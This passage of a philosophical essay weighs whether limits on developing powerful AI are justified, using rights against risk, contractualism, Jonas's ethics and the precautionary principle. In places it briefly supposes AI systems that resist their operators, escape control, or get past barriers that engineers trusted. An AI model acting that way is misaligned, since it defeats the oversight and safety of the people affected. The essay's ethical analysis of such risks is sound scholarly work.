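Another solution is to ignore any probability below some level, say one in 50,000. But if a thousand AI projects each had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing extinction, a regulator using this rule would ignore every one of them, even though their combined risk would be almost 1%.

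The case for limiting AI does not depend on such tiny probabilities if the survey answers of 5% and 10% are even roughly right, but those answers are too unstable to settle the calculation. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk.

### Risk without consent

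Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out consent. Surgeons ask patients before operating, even when the odds are good, and a patient may refuse an operation that would probably help. A company that launched a superintelligence would decide for 8 billion people whether to take the risk, without having asked most of them.

The central objection to imposing risk is that it can wrong people even when it does not injure them. If I play Russian roulette on a stranger and the gun does not fire, I have injured nobody, but most people think I have still wronged the stranger. Philosophers such as David McCarthy and John Oberdiek have therefore argued for a right against being put at risk, as well as a right against harm.

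The scope of such a right is hard to define. If people have a right against all risk, driving is wrong, because every car journey puts pedestrians at some risk without their consent. Nearly everything else would be wrong too, including lighting a stove in a block of flats, which is known as the paralysis problem. A right only against harm that is certain would permit far too much, since even someone who fires a gun at another person may miss. Setting the limit at some probability in between avoids both results, but it is hard to derive a specific number from the idea of a right. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder treats this as an unsolved problem.

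Hansson's solution is that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving can meet this condition because most pedestrians also benefit from cars, buses or deliveries, and licences and speed limits reduce the risk. A factory that poisons a village to make goods for people elsewhere does not meet it, however large the profits.

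It also matters who makes the decision. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sorts people into three overlapping roles: those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. For powerful AI, everyone alive is exposed, and a few company heads and officials decide. Whether everyone would benefit depends on arrangements that do not exist yet. A farmer in a poor country might face the same risk as an AI company's shareholder but get neither the drugs nor the money. On Hansson's view, lifting a limit on AI would take more than safety tests. The farmer would also need a fair share of the benefits, and probably some say in the decision.

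### What could each person accept?

Contractualists have developed a more precise version of this idea. In T. M. Scanlon's theory, an act is right if people can justify it to everyone it affects, meaning that no one has good enough personal reasons to reject the principle behind it. Contractualists compare individual complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so they would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a headache. *So severe and close restraint* sets out the corresponding objection that cost-benefit analysis allows some people's interests to be sacrificed for greater benefits to others.

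Contractualists disagree about risk because a person can complain about the chance of harm or about the harm itself. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains the difference with an example from *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015). A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.

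Contractualists who look at the outcome ("ex post") know that the second vaccine will leave about a thousand children dead. Death is worse than a paralysed leg, so they choose the first. Frick looks at each child's prospects beforehand ("ex ante"). Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine leaves every child with a paralysed leg, so it is worth 8 to each of them. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health, so it is worth 9.99. Frick chooses the second because he can tell each family that it was the best choice for their child.

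Frick's approach does not forbid everyday risks such as driving. Driving exposes each person to a small risk and gives most people a larger benefit, so they have little reason to reject it beforehand. But James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma. If people can object on the basis of actual outcomes, the risks of most public policy are hard to justify. If they can object only on the basis of their prospects, contractualism becomes difficult to distinguish from the cost-benefit analysis it was meant to replace.

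Rüger attacks Frick's version with another example. A villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. He will either shoot and kill the person in the weak box or shoot at the other 25, who will be permanently disfigured by broken glass but have lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, contractualists spare that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. Each hostage's prospects are then worth about 9.62 if the villain kills one person and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick would have to let one die. Rüger thinks that not knowing who is in the weak box should make no difference.

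Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes that only real chance, not ignorance, should weaken a complaint. A finished AI model may already have a settled but undetected tendency to resist its operators. Much of what the operators call risk would then be ignorance, and Steuwer's view would give them a weaker excuse for launching the model than Frick's would.

### When everyone shares the risk

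With the second vaccine, some children will almost certainly die. With a 0.1% chance of extinction, everybody might die but probably nobody will, so an ex post contractualist cannot object that somebody is sure to be killed. An ex ante contractualist sees no difference, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, as in Jones's model. If extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, much of the reason must be the loss of future generations. Contractualists have trouble counting that loss, because people who never exist cannot complain.

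If everyone also shared the benefits, Frick's argument might seem to support launching, because a launch could be in everyone's interest. On Bostrom's figures, even a young person with 60 more years to live would be better off with an immediate launch than with no launch ever, at any risk below about 96%.

Whether delaying powerful AI by a year benefits someone depends partly on their own chance of dying that year. Bostrom notes that healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a 0.05 to 0.08% chance of dying each year. A year's delay is good for them if it cuts the risk from AI by as little as 0.08 percentage points. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year would need a cut of nearly 10 points.

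Suppose that a year's delay would cut the risk from 5% to 4%, and that AI would save everyone still alive at the launch. The world should then wait, according to the break-even calculation. But waiting lowers the sick person's chance of survival by 8.6 points, from 95% to 86.4%, whereas launching now lowers the young person's chance by only about 0.9 points. The sick person has a much stronger complaint, so an ex ante contractualist would launch, even though contractualism is often the more cautious theory.

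A defender of rights can object that these complaints are of different kinds. The sick person would die of a disease the developers failed to prevent, while the young person would die because of something the developers did. Most people think doing harm is harder to justify than failing to help, which is why a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. If that distinction applies here, the sick person has a claim to help, but not to help that puts others at risk. Consequentialists reject the distinction, and much of the dispute over pausing AI depends on this disagreement.

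Consent cannot settle the matter either. A patient can decline surgery, but people who reject the risk of launching powerful AI would still be exposed to it if others went ahead. Giving each person a veto would again lead to paralysis, and a majority vote would impose the risk on the minority. Voters already make some dangerous decisions for everyone, such as whether to go to war, but few of those put all of humanity at risk.

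### What kind of limit would follow?

Each theory supports a limit on powerful AI under some conditions. On the four-part test, their answers differ most about what would lift it:

| | Consequentialism | A right against risk (Hansson) | Ex ante contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it bar? | Launching while another year's wait would do more good than harm | Exposing people to serious risk outside a fair system | Launching when someone has a stronger complaint than anyone has against waiting |
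| Why does that outrank the benefits? | The expected losses are larger | Benefits to others cannot by themselves override the right | Small gains to many people do not add up |
| Whom does it bind? | Anyone whose delay would lower the overall risk | Anyone who would impose the risk | Anyone who would impose the risk |
| What would lift it? | Safety work that no longer repays the delay | Low enough risk, with benefits and influence fairly shared | Prospects that leave nobody with the stronger complaint against launching |

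A consequentialist limit depends on estimates of AI's risks and benefits. If a year's delay would cut the risk by half a percentage point, the limit is justified when AI would prevent half of all deaths, but not when it would prevent all of them. Developers know the most about both numbers, and they gain if the estimates favor launching. As with option value, the limit would also have to cover any rival who could launch instead.

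Consequentialists therefore have their own reason to want a firmer rule. A town sets a speed limit instead of letting each driver calculate the best speed, because drivers in a hurry would get it wrong. Similarly, a government could fix the highest acceptable risk from AI before any company had a finished model to sell. People would sometimes lose benefits that a perfect calculation would have allowed, but the rule could still produce better results than calculations by developers with money at stake.

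A right against risk is already firm in this way, since benefits to others do not weaken it. Its weakness is that the threshold for violating it is unclear. Hansson's conditions would probably rule out imposing a 10% chance of extinction on people who had no say, and would probably permit a one-in-a-trillion chance. The theory gives a regulator little guidance on risks between those figures, and the regulator would also have to judge whether a new system exceeds the threshold without knowing its probability of causing extinction.

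## Does precaution supply the missing rule?

There is no reliable estimate of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Philosophers and diplomats have proposed two ways to decide what to do when a technology might cause grave harm of unknown probability. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) thought that the worse forecast should prevail if humanity itself is at stake. The more flexible precautionary principle holds that serious possible harm can justify restraint before anyone has proved that the harm will occur.

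### Power without foresight

Jonas (1973), in *Technology and Responsibility*, argued that earlier moral thinkers could assume that the effects of human action did not reach very far. He illustrated this with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at how people plough the earth and net the fish of the sea, but treats both as beyond lasting harm. Moral rules such as loving one's neighbour covered people who lived at the same time and usually in the same place. An ordinary decent person knew enough to follow them, and nobody held him responsible for the remote effects of a well-meant act.

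In Jonas's view, modern technology ended this. Its effects spread across the planet, add up and are often irreversible, so people must keep acting in conditions that earlier experience does not cover. They now have a duty to find out what their actions will do, but they learn to build things faster than they learn to predict the results. He concludes that people must allow for their ignorance and restrain their power accordingly. OpenAI's slowness to notice the break-ins of July 2026 showed the same gap between building and predicting on a small scale.

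Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He contrasts it with Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could will as universal law. A principle fails Kant's test if it contradicts itself. Someone can want the present generation to live well and humanity to end afterwards without contradiction, so Kant's test would not rule that out. Jonas addresses his imperative to public policy because private conduct rarely has effects on that scale.

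The word "genuine" makes the imperative broader than a ban on extinction. De Oliveira (2025) explains in *Technology as a Threat to the Image of Human Being* that Jonas wanted to preserve human nature as well as human survival, and above all people's freedom and capacity for responsibility. De Oliveira writes mainly about biotechnology, but he lists control by machines among the greatest dangers Jonas saw. A world in which AI kept everyone fed, healthy and powerless would violate the imperative, even though it would score very well if only lives were counted.

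### Letting the worse forecast prevail

Jonas sets out his rule for decisions in his best-known book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He bases his ethics on metaphysics, the study of what exists and what it is like, rather than on religion. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) traces his argument that a prophecy of doom should take priority over a prophecy of bliss, because technology can now put everything at stake and its effects can't be fully predicted. The argument rests on the axiom that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole.

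Jonas called his method the "heuristics of fear", a heuristic being an aid to discovery. He thought people know what they do not want much sooner than they know what they want. He therefore argued that they should imagine the distant results of a technology and let themselves be moved by them, even though they will not live to see them. For example, someone who imagines courts run by software that no judge can overrule may discover that they care more about being able to appeal than about accurate verdicts. Jonas distinguished this deliberate fear from the panic people feel in immediate danger.

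This is a sensible way to find out what people value. An imagined case can do that even if it is very unlikely, as Jonas says. But it does not follow that an unlikely disaster should defeat a likely benefit. For that, he needs the axiom against gambling with humanity, and he tries to derive it from the nature of life. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, and Dinneen both describe the derivation, which runs roughly as follows:

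1. Living things have purposes, since even the simplest organism works to keep itself alive.
2. The capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and far better than a world without purposes.
3. Human beings alone can take responsibility for other living things.
4. The first duty is therefore to make sure that beings capable of responsibility go on existing.

Jonas's move from purposes to value is doubtful. A malaria parasite works to stay alive too, which shows at most that its survival matters to the parasite. Jonas says that people grasp the superiority of purpose by intuition, but he concedes in an endnote, which Dinneen examines at length, that his axiom exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible views. Bertrand (2019) similarly argues in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* that Jonas assumed reason alone could establish such a metaphysics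 but never really showed that it could.

AI raises a further problem for the conclusion. If a machine could have purposes and take responsibility, a world of such machines might satisfy the first duty without any people in it. Jonas would probably deny that a machine could have purposes, because he thought purpose began with metabolism, the chemical exchange by which an organism maintains itself. But people would have to accept that premise too.

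Hardly anyone needs Jonas's metaphysics to believe that extinction would be terrible. But without it, extinction is a very large loss that people can weigh against other losses by expected value, so a large enough benefit could justify some risk. Jonas wanted the duty to prevent extinction to hold even if future people were mostly unhappy. Such a duty would give a limit on AI the absolute priority its supporters want, but only for people who accept an axiom he could not prove.

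### Who would enforce it?

Jonas doubted that people in rich democracies would give up comforts for later generations. In his book he considered whether an ecological crisis might require a well-meaning tyranny, and whether its leaders might have to use Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood told for the public good. Kerry Whiteside, who has written on precaution in environmental politics, concluded that Jonas's reasoning leads to ecological authoritarianism.

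Dinneen defends Jonas by reading these passages as part of the heuristics of fear, in which Jonas describes the tyranny so that people will restrain themselves before anyone has to force them. Jonas wanted the solution to come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", and he hoped the grim truth might inspire ordinary people without any lie, which supports this reading. But he also compared regimes in some detail and admired the enthusiasm for sacrifice that Marxism could inspire, which is more than a warning required.

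Jonas's imperative does not itself require tyranny, since a parliament could adopt it by an ordinary vote. The rule about forecasts is more dangerous. If the worse forecast always prevails, whoever makes the forecasts has a veto. The public can't easily check their forecasts, because a ban that worked would prevent the disaster that might have proved them right. Jonas thought it unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well, since their warning may be the reason. That is fair, but people who raised a false alarm can say the same. With AI, the imperative also conflicts with itself, because an authority strong enough to police every data centre on Earth could threaten the freedom that makes human life genuine. Bertrand considers it an open question how a democracy would apply Jonas's principle.

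### Jonas and the call to shut AI down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, refused to sign the open letter of March 2023 because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large computing clusters used for training, cap the computing power anyone may use, track sales of specialised chips and, if necessary, destroy data centres by air strike. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least 30 years.

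Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção* ("Between destruction and redemption"), draws on Jonas to defend this call. Henriques, a philosopher at the Federal University of Alagoas in Brazil, does not claim the technical knowledge to judge Yudkowsky's forecast. He argues that if the critics are right and nobody pauses, everyone dies and future generations never exist, whereas if the enthusiasts are right, a pause would sacrifice only some technical progress and commercial competition. He considers this reasoning common sense but doubts that it will prevail.

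The comparison leaves out most of the losses that enthusiasts expect from a pause, above all the lives that AI might have saved in that time. Henriques could answer that extinction would still be far worse, but he would then be weighing one loss against another and would need to know how likely each is.

Henriques would lift the pause once there is enough data to rule out the bad forecasts. That condition would be hard to meet, because he also holds that the mere possibility of destruction justifies a pause, and testing cannot show that destruction is impossible. According to Bertrand, Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away. A limit that rests on Jonas's rule alone would therefore probably be permanent. Bertrand contrasts Jonas's view with the precautionary principle, under which governments take provisional measures and adjust them as science advances.

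### Weak and strong precaution

Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* quotes two of the best-known versions of the principle. In Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when the threatened damage is serious or irreversible. A conference of scientists and campaigners went further in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, saying that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect.

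The Rio wording is usually called weak because it only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Applied to AI, it would prevent a government from ignoring loss of control merely because much of the literature on it is speculative. The government could still decide that a limit costs too much. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) describes a strong form, in which uncertainty is itself a reason to act and people who cannot rule out serious harm must take serious measures to prevent it. This form could justify a precedence constraint, since a developer who could not rule out losing control would have to stop.

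Critics object that the weak form is trivial and the strong form incoherent. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic to make the second charge. Regulations carry risks too, so a principle that forbids every risk of serious harm also forbids the regulations it recommends. Nobody can rule out that powerful AI would kill everyone, or that a ban would leave humanity defenceless against a new disease, so the strong principle forbids both building AI and banning it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they tend to focus on one danger at a time.

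Steel considers several replies and finds most of them inadequate. One is to ignore dangers that lack a minimum of evidence. This removes far-fetched fears, but the contradiction returns whenever the dangers of the precaution also meet that minimum. Another is that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them, as a defender of rights would say of the sick patient who wants AI launched soon. Steel answers that a government also acts when it imposes a regulation, so it is responsible for the harm the regulation causes. This is a good answer when the regulation itself injures people, but it is less clear that officials harm a patient by stopping a company from helping him in a way that endangers everyone else.

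### Looking only at the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to save the principle by limiting where it applies. His article *A core precautionary principle* (2006) uses the maximin rule, under which people compare the worst outcomes of their options and choose the option with the least bad one. Henriques's comparison has this form. The numbers in the table below are invented, and −1,000 stands for ruin.

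| | AI stays under control | AI escapes control | Worst outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Build | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Wait | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The rule requires waiting because the worst outcome of waiting is much milder than the worst outcome of building. This would still be true if the gain from building were 10,000 instead of 100, because the rule ignores the better outcomes. It can also be applied without estimating the probability of losing control. The rule therefore gives a limit the priority that a precedence constraint needs.

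The rule would be absurd in everyday life. Someone who followed it would never cross a road to collect a prize, because the worst outcome of crossing is death. Gardiner therefore restricts it to cases where people have no reliable probabilities and care little about what they could gain above the safe minimum that the precaution secures. The worst outcome of the alternatives must also be unacceptable, and the precaution must prevent it.

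AI fits the condition about probabilities fairly well, since experts' estimates of the danger differ widely. But their disagreement is not total ignorance, and someone who trusts even a rough range may reasonably want to use it. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) suggests that the condition may matter less than it seems, because people can have good reason to give more attention to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities. The paper argues that this is a better basis for precaution than ignorance.

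The condition about gains is the most disputed. If AI mainly made rich people richer, many could do without it, and Charles Jones's models with a ceiling on welfare lead to a similar conclusion. But the promised gains include cures. Life without powerful AI may be an acceptable minimum for a healthy 25-year-old, but a patient with an untreatable cancer has no safe minimum to fall back on and may care about little except the possible gain. Jonas questioned whether much longer lives would be good for humanity, since a world with few deaths would also have few births and little of the freshness that young people bring. Even if he was right about ageing, his argument would not apply to curing a child with leukaemia.

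Human extinction clearly meets the condition about an unacceptable worst outcome, and for most people so does permanent loss of control. But the argument for precaution also requires that every available alternative carry that danger. If developers could train and test somewhat stronger systems in real isolation, a ban on all further work would not be the only way to avoid ruin. Finally, as with option value, waiting helps only if everyone who could build the system waits.

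Gardiner's restrictions therefore support a limit on AI only for people who can accept life without AI, and only if the limit binds nearly everyone. Steel also thinks cases meeting all the conditions are too easy. Almost any reasonable rule recommends a measure that requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, so such cases do not show which rule to follow when the sacrifice is large. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that a single rule captures what people mean by precaution, and finds a better model in the varied practices of navigation.

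### A disaster that only AI could prevent

Maximin fails if we add just one possibility to the table, a pandemic that would kill everyone unless powerful AI found a treatment in time.

| | AI stays under control, no pandemic | AI escapes control | Pandemic that only AI could stop | Worst outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Build | +100 | −1,000 | +100 | −1,000 |
| Wait | −10 | −10 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

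Both options now have the same worst outcome, so maximin no longer decides between them. This holds even if the pandemic has a one-in-a-million chance and losing control of AI has a one-in-ten chance, because maximin doesn't take probabilities into account. The natural way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst outcomes, which are +100 for building and −10 for waiting. Building would now be the better choice under a rule that seemed to favour caution.

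Maximin is also too sensitive to small changes in the disasters. It would favor waiting if a few people survived the pandemic, so that waiting scored −990 there, but building if a few survived the loss of control instead. No government should base this decision on a guess about which disaster would leave slightly more survivors.

A related rule, minimax regret, avoids some of this but lets benefits affect the decision. People using it work out how far each option could, at worst, fall short of the best they could have done, and choose the option with the smallest shortfall. In the first table, building could fall short by 990 and waiting by 110, so they would wait. If the gain from building were 2,000, waiting could fall short by 2,010, so they would build, while people using maximin would still wait. Steel points out that different writers have based the precautionary principle on each of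 these rules, and that it can't be both.

Buchak proposes a less extreme rule for climate policy, which gives worse outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. With two outcomes, a cautious person might value an option as

worst outcome + p² × (better outcome − worst outcome)

where p is the probability of the better outcome. Squaring p makes it smaller, so the chance of a good result counts for less. In the first table, ordinary averaging favours building when the risk of losing control is below 10%. Buchak's formula favours it only when the risk is below about 5%.

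The formula also gives an answer in the pandemic case. Suppose the chance of losing control is 6%, which makes building worth about −28. If the chance of the pandemic is 0.5%, waiting is worth about −20 and is the better choice. If it is 2%, waiting is worth about −49 and building is better. The answer now depends, as it should, on the relative likelihood of the two disasters.

Reasonable people differ in how much risk they will take for themselves. Buchak argues that someone choosing for others, without knowing their attitudes to risk, should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. This seems right for a company that would expose 8 billion people to a risk without asking them, though for a dying patient the outcome to guard against may be delay. But Buchak's rule needs probabilities, which brings back the difficulty the regulator started with. It also lets large enough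 benefits justify a risk, so it supports a limit that is stricter than the one ordinary cost-benefit analysis would set, but not absolute.

### Proportionate precaution

Steel thinks the best answer to Sunstein is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the danger it is meant to prevent. The usual vague form of this idea does not help much, because even a mild precaution might have dangerous effects. Steel makes it more precise with two requirements. Consistency requires that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires people to prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass.

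Each version of the precautionary principle has to specify how much harm and how much evidence will trigger it. Suppose a government bans any activity if there is a credible account of how it could cause human extinction and some observed evidence for the main steps. Building systems that people may be unable to stop probably qualifies, since there is an account of why such systems might resist control, and AI agents have already got past barriers that engineers trusted. The pandemic in the table is less well supported, because someone would have to show that a disease could kill everyone and that narrower AI, vaccines and quarantine would all fail to stop it. On present evidence, a ban on building such systems would pass the consistency requirement.

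The air strikes Yudkowsky proposes would probably fail this test. If a government bombed a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, that country might retaliate, and it is well understood how such a conflict could become a nuclear war. A government that gave up AI because of a credible danger of extinction could hardly accept the risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban. Inspections, controls on chip sales and agreed penalties would be easier to defend.

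Efficiency then favours a narrow limit over a general halt. Suppose a ban on training systems that developers cannot show they could stop would prevent the disaster as well as a ban on all AI research. People should then choose the narrower ban, which would let work continue on medical AI that its operators can easily switch off. The benefits of AI affect which precaution people choose but do not remove the need for one. This approach keeps much of the priority that Jonas wanted without requiring anyone to accept his metaphysics, although evidence that the ban itself was equally dangerous could still defeat the case for it.

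Proportionality does not determine how much evidence is needed to impose the limit or to lift it. Steel discusses an argument that such standards always involve a value judgement, because they depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Wrongly keeping the limit delays the benefits, but wrongly lifting it may be impossible to correct, so a regulator should demand much stronger evidence to lift the limit than to impose it. The regulator would still have to name tests that a safe system could pass.

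## How much ethics can be settled in advance?

A regulator cannot choose the tests a safe AI must pass without deciding what counts as safe, which is partly a moral question. People who want to settle such questions before powerful AI is built could agree on a moral theory, list the outcomes they rule out, or choose a procedure for making decisions later. Settling on a theory requires the most agreement, while listing outcomes depends more on foresight.

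### A theory to build in

Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, asks how people can build values into machines when they have no consistent moral theory of their own. Her example is a rescue robot whose programmer has to choose between two conflicting moral views. Suppose the robot can reach either five trapped people or one other, but not all six. A consequentialist would send it to the five. Someone who thinks that everybody has a right to an equal chance of rescue might have it toss a coin, which gives each person a 50% chance but saves only three of them on average.

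Researchers have tried to write moral reasoning in formal languages designed for duties, deliberation or consequences. Spiegel finds that each leaves too much open when used alone, and that they contradict one another when combined. She wants a new science of norms and thinks that developing it will probably depend on advances in AI, which she admits may look circular. If she is right, people cannot finish this science before building more advanced AI, unless fairly modest systems turn out to be enough to develop it.

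But the rescue robot does not need a complete ethical theory. A rescue service could decide to send it to the larger group and publish that rule, as hospitals publish rules for treating the most urgent cases first. The rule would be consistent, but some people would still think it wrong, and their disagreement is a bigger obstacle than any contradiction in the programming.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that people do not need to find the true moral theory and put it into machines. Every leading theory in Western philosophy either has implications that most people find unacceptable or leaves too many cases undecided. Even if someone did find the true theory, they could not prove it to everyone else, because reasonable people start from different beliefs. Building it into a powerful technology would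 mean imposing it on people who disagree. Gabriel instead looks for principles that people can accept as fair while still disagreeing about morality, and he considers three ways of finding them.

One approach is to look for principles that people already share for different reasons, which the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Human rights are the best candidate. Religious believers may support them because they hold life sacred, and others because human rights reduce suffering. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, such as violence against a person, and give little guidance about what an AI should pursue. Gabriel considers it premature to speak of a consensus on AI itself. Companies wrote the largest share of the published AI ethics codes, and Africa, Central Asia and much of Latin America had little part in them.

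Gabriel also borrows Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own position or moral beliefs. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and might insist that it benefit the worst off. "Somewhat more tentatively", he adds, they might want opportunities for human control. This supports a limit on powerful AI, but not an absolute one, because people behind the veil would have to consider that they could turn out to be a healthy 20-year-old or a patient who will die while AI is delayed.

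The remaining way is to combine people's actual views, for example by voting, which can go wrong even when everyone votes sincerely. Imagine three equal groups of voters:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | Launch now | Wait a year | Ban |
| Cautious voters | Wait a year | Ban | Launch now |
| Opponents of half measures | Ban | Launch now | Wait a year |

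Two of the three groups prefer launching to waiting, two prefer waiting to a ban, and two prefer a ban to launching, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Gabriel notes that economists have proved many theorems about problems like this, but he still thinks voting and public debate can give principles a legitimacy that philosophers' arguments cannot. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise favors principles that come from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse.

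The choice of procedure is itself a moral choice, as the Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* points out. Somebody has to decide whether individuals or states get votes, and whether anyone speaks for animals or future people. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour a "parliamentary approach", based on a moral parliament in which rival theories have seats according to their plausibility. That would help one person who is unsure what to believe, but Gabriel objects that people would still disagree about how many seats each theory deserves.

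Gabriel is right that fairness is a more realistic aim than truth, but it is still demanding if the principles have to cover everything an AI might do. People are more likely to agree on a few things it must never do.

### Will people still judge the same way?

A list of forbidden outcomes is useful only if its writers foresee the right problems. The writers also assume that people will keep judging those outcomes as they do now, but technology can change those judgments. Philosophers call this techno-moral change, and their standard example is how the mechanical ventilator changed the meaning of death.

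Before the ventilator, when a person's brain stopped working, their breathing and heartbeat soon stopped too. From the early 1950s, doctors could pump air into such patients' lungs and keep their hearts beating. *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* (Halsband, 2025) describes these patients as dead by the standard of brain activity and alive by the standard of heart function. Meanwhile, surgeons were learning to transplant organs, with the first successful kidney transplant in 1954 and the first heart transplant in 1967. They were not supposed to take organs from a ventilated patient who was still alive, so they needed to know which standard counted.

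Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, describe how long it took to answer. In 1957 anaesthesiologists turned to Pope Pius XII, who said that defining death was a job for doctors. Two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his statement, one that doctors could do everything possible to keep such patients alive and the other that they could withdraw treatment. Specialists at a meeting in 1966 could not agree on whether to redefine death. Two years later a Harvard committee proposed criteria for brain death, which soon became widely accepted, although critics thought the committee had been too concerned with the supply of organs. American law now puts the two standards on an equal footing, according to The New Atlantis' *What and When Is Death?*

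A committee setting ethical limits for future ventilators in 1945 could have ruled that surgeons must wait until a donor is dead, and that rule would still be in force today. But the committee would have had no reason to say whether a patient with a beating heart and a destroyed brain was dead. People later decided that such patients were dead, which changed whom the rule protected.

Tsjalling Swierstra, a Dutch philosopher who helped develop the theory of techno-moral change, explains how this happens in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (2013). He describes morality as normally "cold", a set of routines that people follow without thinking. When a new technology upsets a routine, people have to argue about it, and morality turns into "hot" ethics until they settle on a new routine. Technology can also create duties. Nobody has to rescue a drowning man if rescue is impossible, but a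 person with a boat may have to. Swierstra concludes that "can" sometimes implies "ought". This is a problem for the Ethics Centre's rule that "ought" should come before "can", since some duties do not arise until people are able to act.

In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) list six ways technology changes moral beliefs. It can add options, as the ventilator did, or make a decision easier or harder. It can enable new relationships, and change the burdens or the balance of power in existing ones. It can also change how people perceive a situation. Powerful AI could plausibly do all six at once, which would make later moral standards very hard to predict.

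Later standards will not necessarily be better. Danaher and Sætra distinguish social morality, which is what people believe and do, from ideal morality, which is what is actually right, and they claim only that technology changes social morality. If AI had been making decisions for 20 years, hardly anyone might mind that those decisions could not be appealed. People might have learned that appeals achieved little, or they might have grown so dependent on AI that they stopped wanting them. Their acceptance would not show which had happened. Techno-moral change is therefore a reason to doubt both early judgements about AI and the judgements of people who have lived with it for a long time.

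Some ethical standards hardly change. *Forging a fit between technology and morality* (2010), a history of Dutch debates about organ transplants, found that bodily integrity and self-determination had proved very robust, enough to contribute to a shortage of organs. People who want a lasting list of ethical limits should probably base it on values like these and expect to argue later about how they apply.

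Nickel and colleagues add that a technology can unsettle people before anyone uses it, just because it has become possible. They offer this as a criticism of Swierstra's theory, which explains disruption by changes in routine. Their point is also mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to discuss AI early, because moral argument can begin before the product is finished.

### The technological horizon

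Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, is more confident about foresight. He defends anticipatory ethics in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. He thinks it is especially needed when four conditions hold:

1. The technology is advancing rapidly.
2. Little time may pass between a discovery and its use throughout society.
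3. The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
4. People have some means of influencing the outcome beforehand.

Lazar accepts that the second condition is contentious for AI, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect new technology to spread slowly. He replies that companies can deliver a new model to billions of people in a software update. Google's original search method took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of users, but by 2010, research on predicting which links people would click could reach 700 million Facebook users within months of a conference. On the fourth condition, he thinks AI gives ethicists an unusual opportunity to help design the technology, whereas with human cloning they can only advise on whether scientists should do it.

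Lazar's main evidence that anticipation works is the research on biased algorithms. Researchers warned that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and they proposed remedies. Lazar thinks this is a large part of why the harm has been smaller than their work might have led people to fear. He may be right, though it is hard to know how much harm there would have been without their work. Several of his cases, including a photo service that gave racist labels, involved products already in use. These cases show that early correction can work, but a supporter of prior limits needs evidence that the limits can be settled before a product is in use.

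Some critics say that ethicists who discuss future AI spread the industry's hype and distract people from present harms. Lazar answers that ethicists can study what would happen *if* a system had certain abilities without endorsing anyone's claim that it will have them. Whether attention to one problem reduces attention to another is a factual question that nobody can settle in advance. He also thinks that future harms may be worse than present ones, and that ethicists should study futures in which AI does not kill everyone as well as those in which it does.

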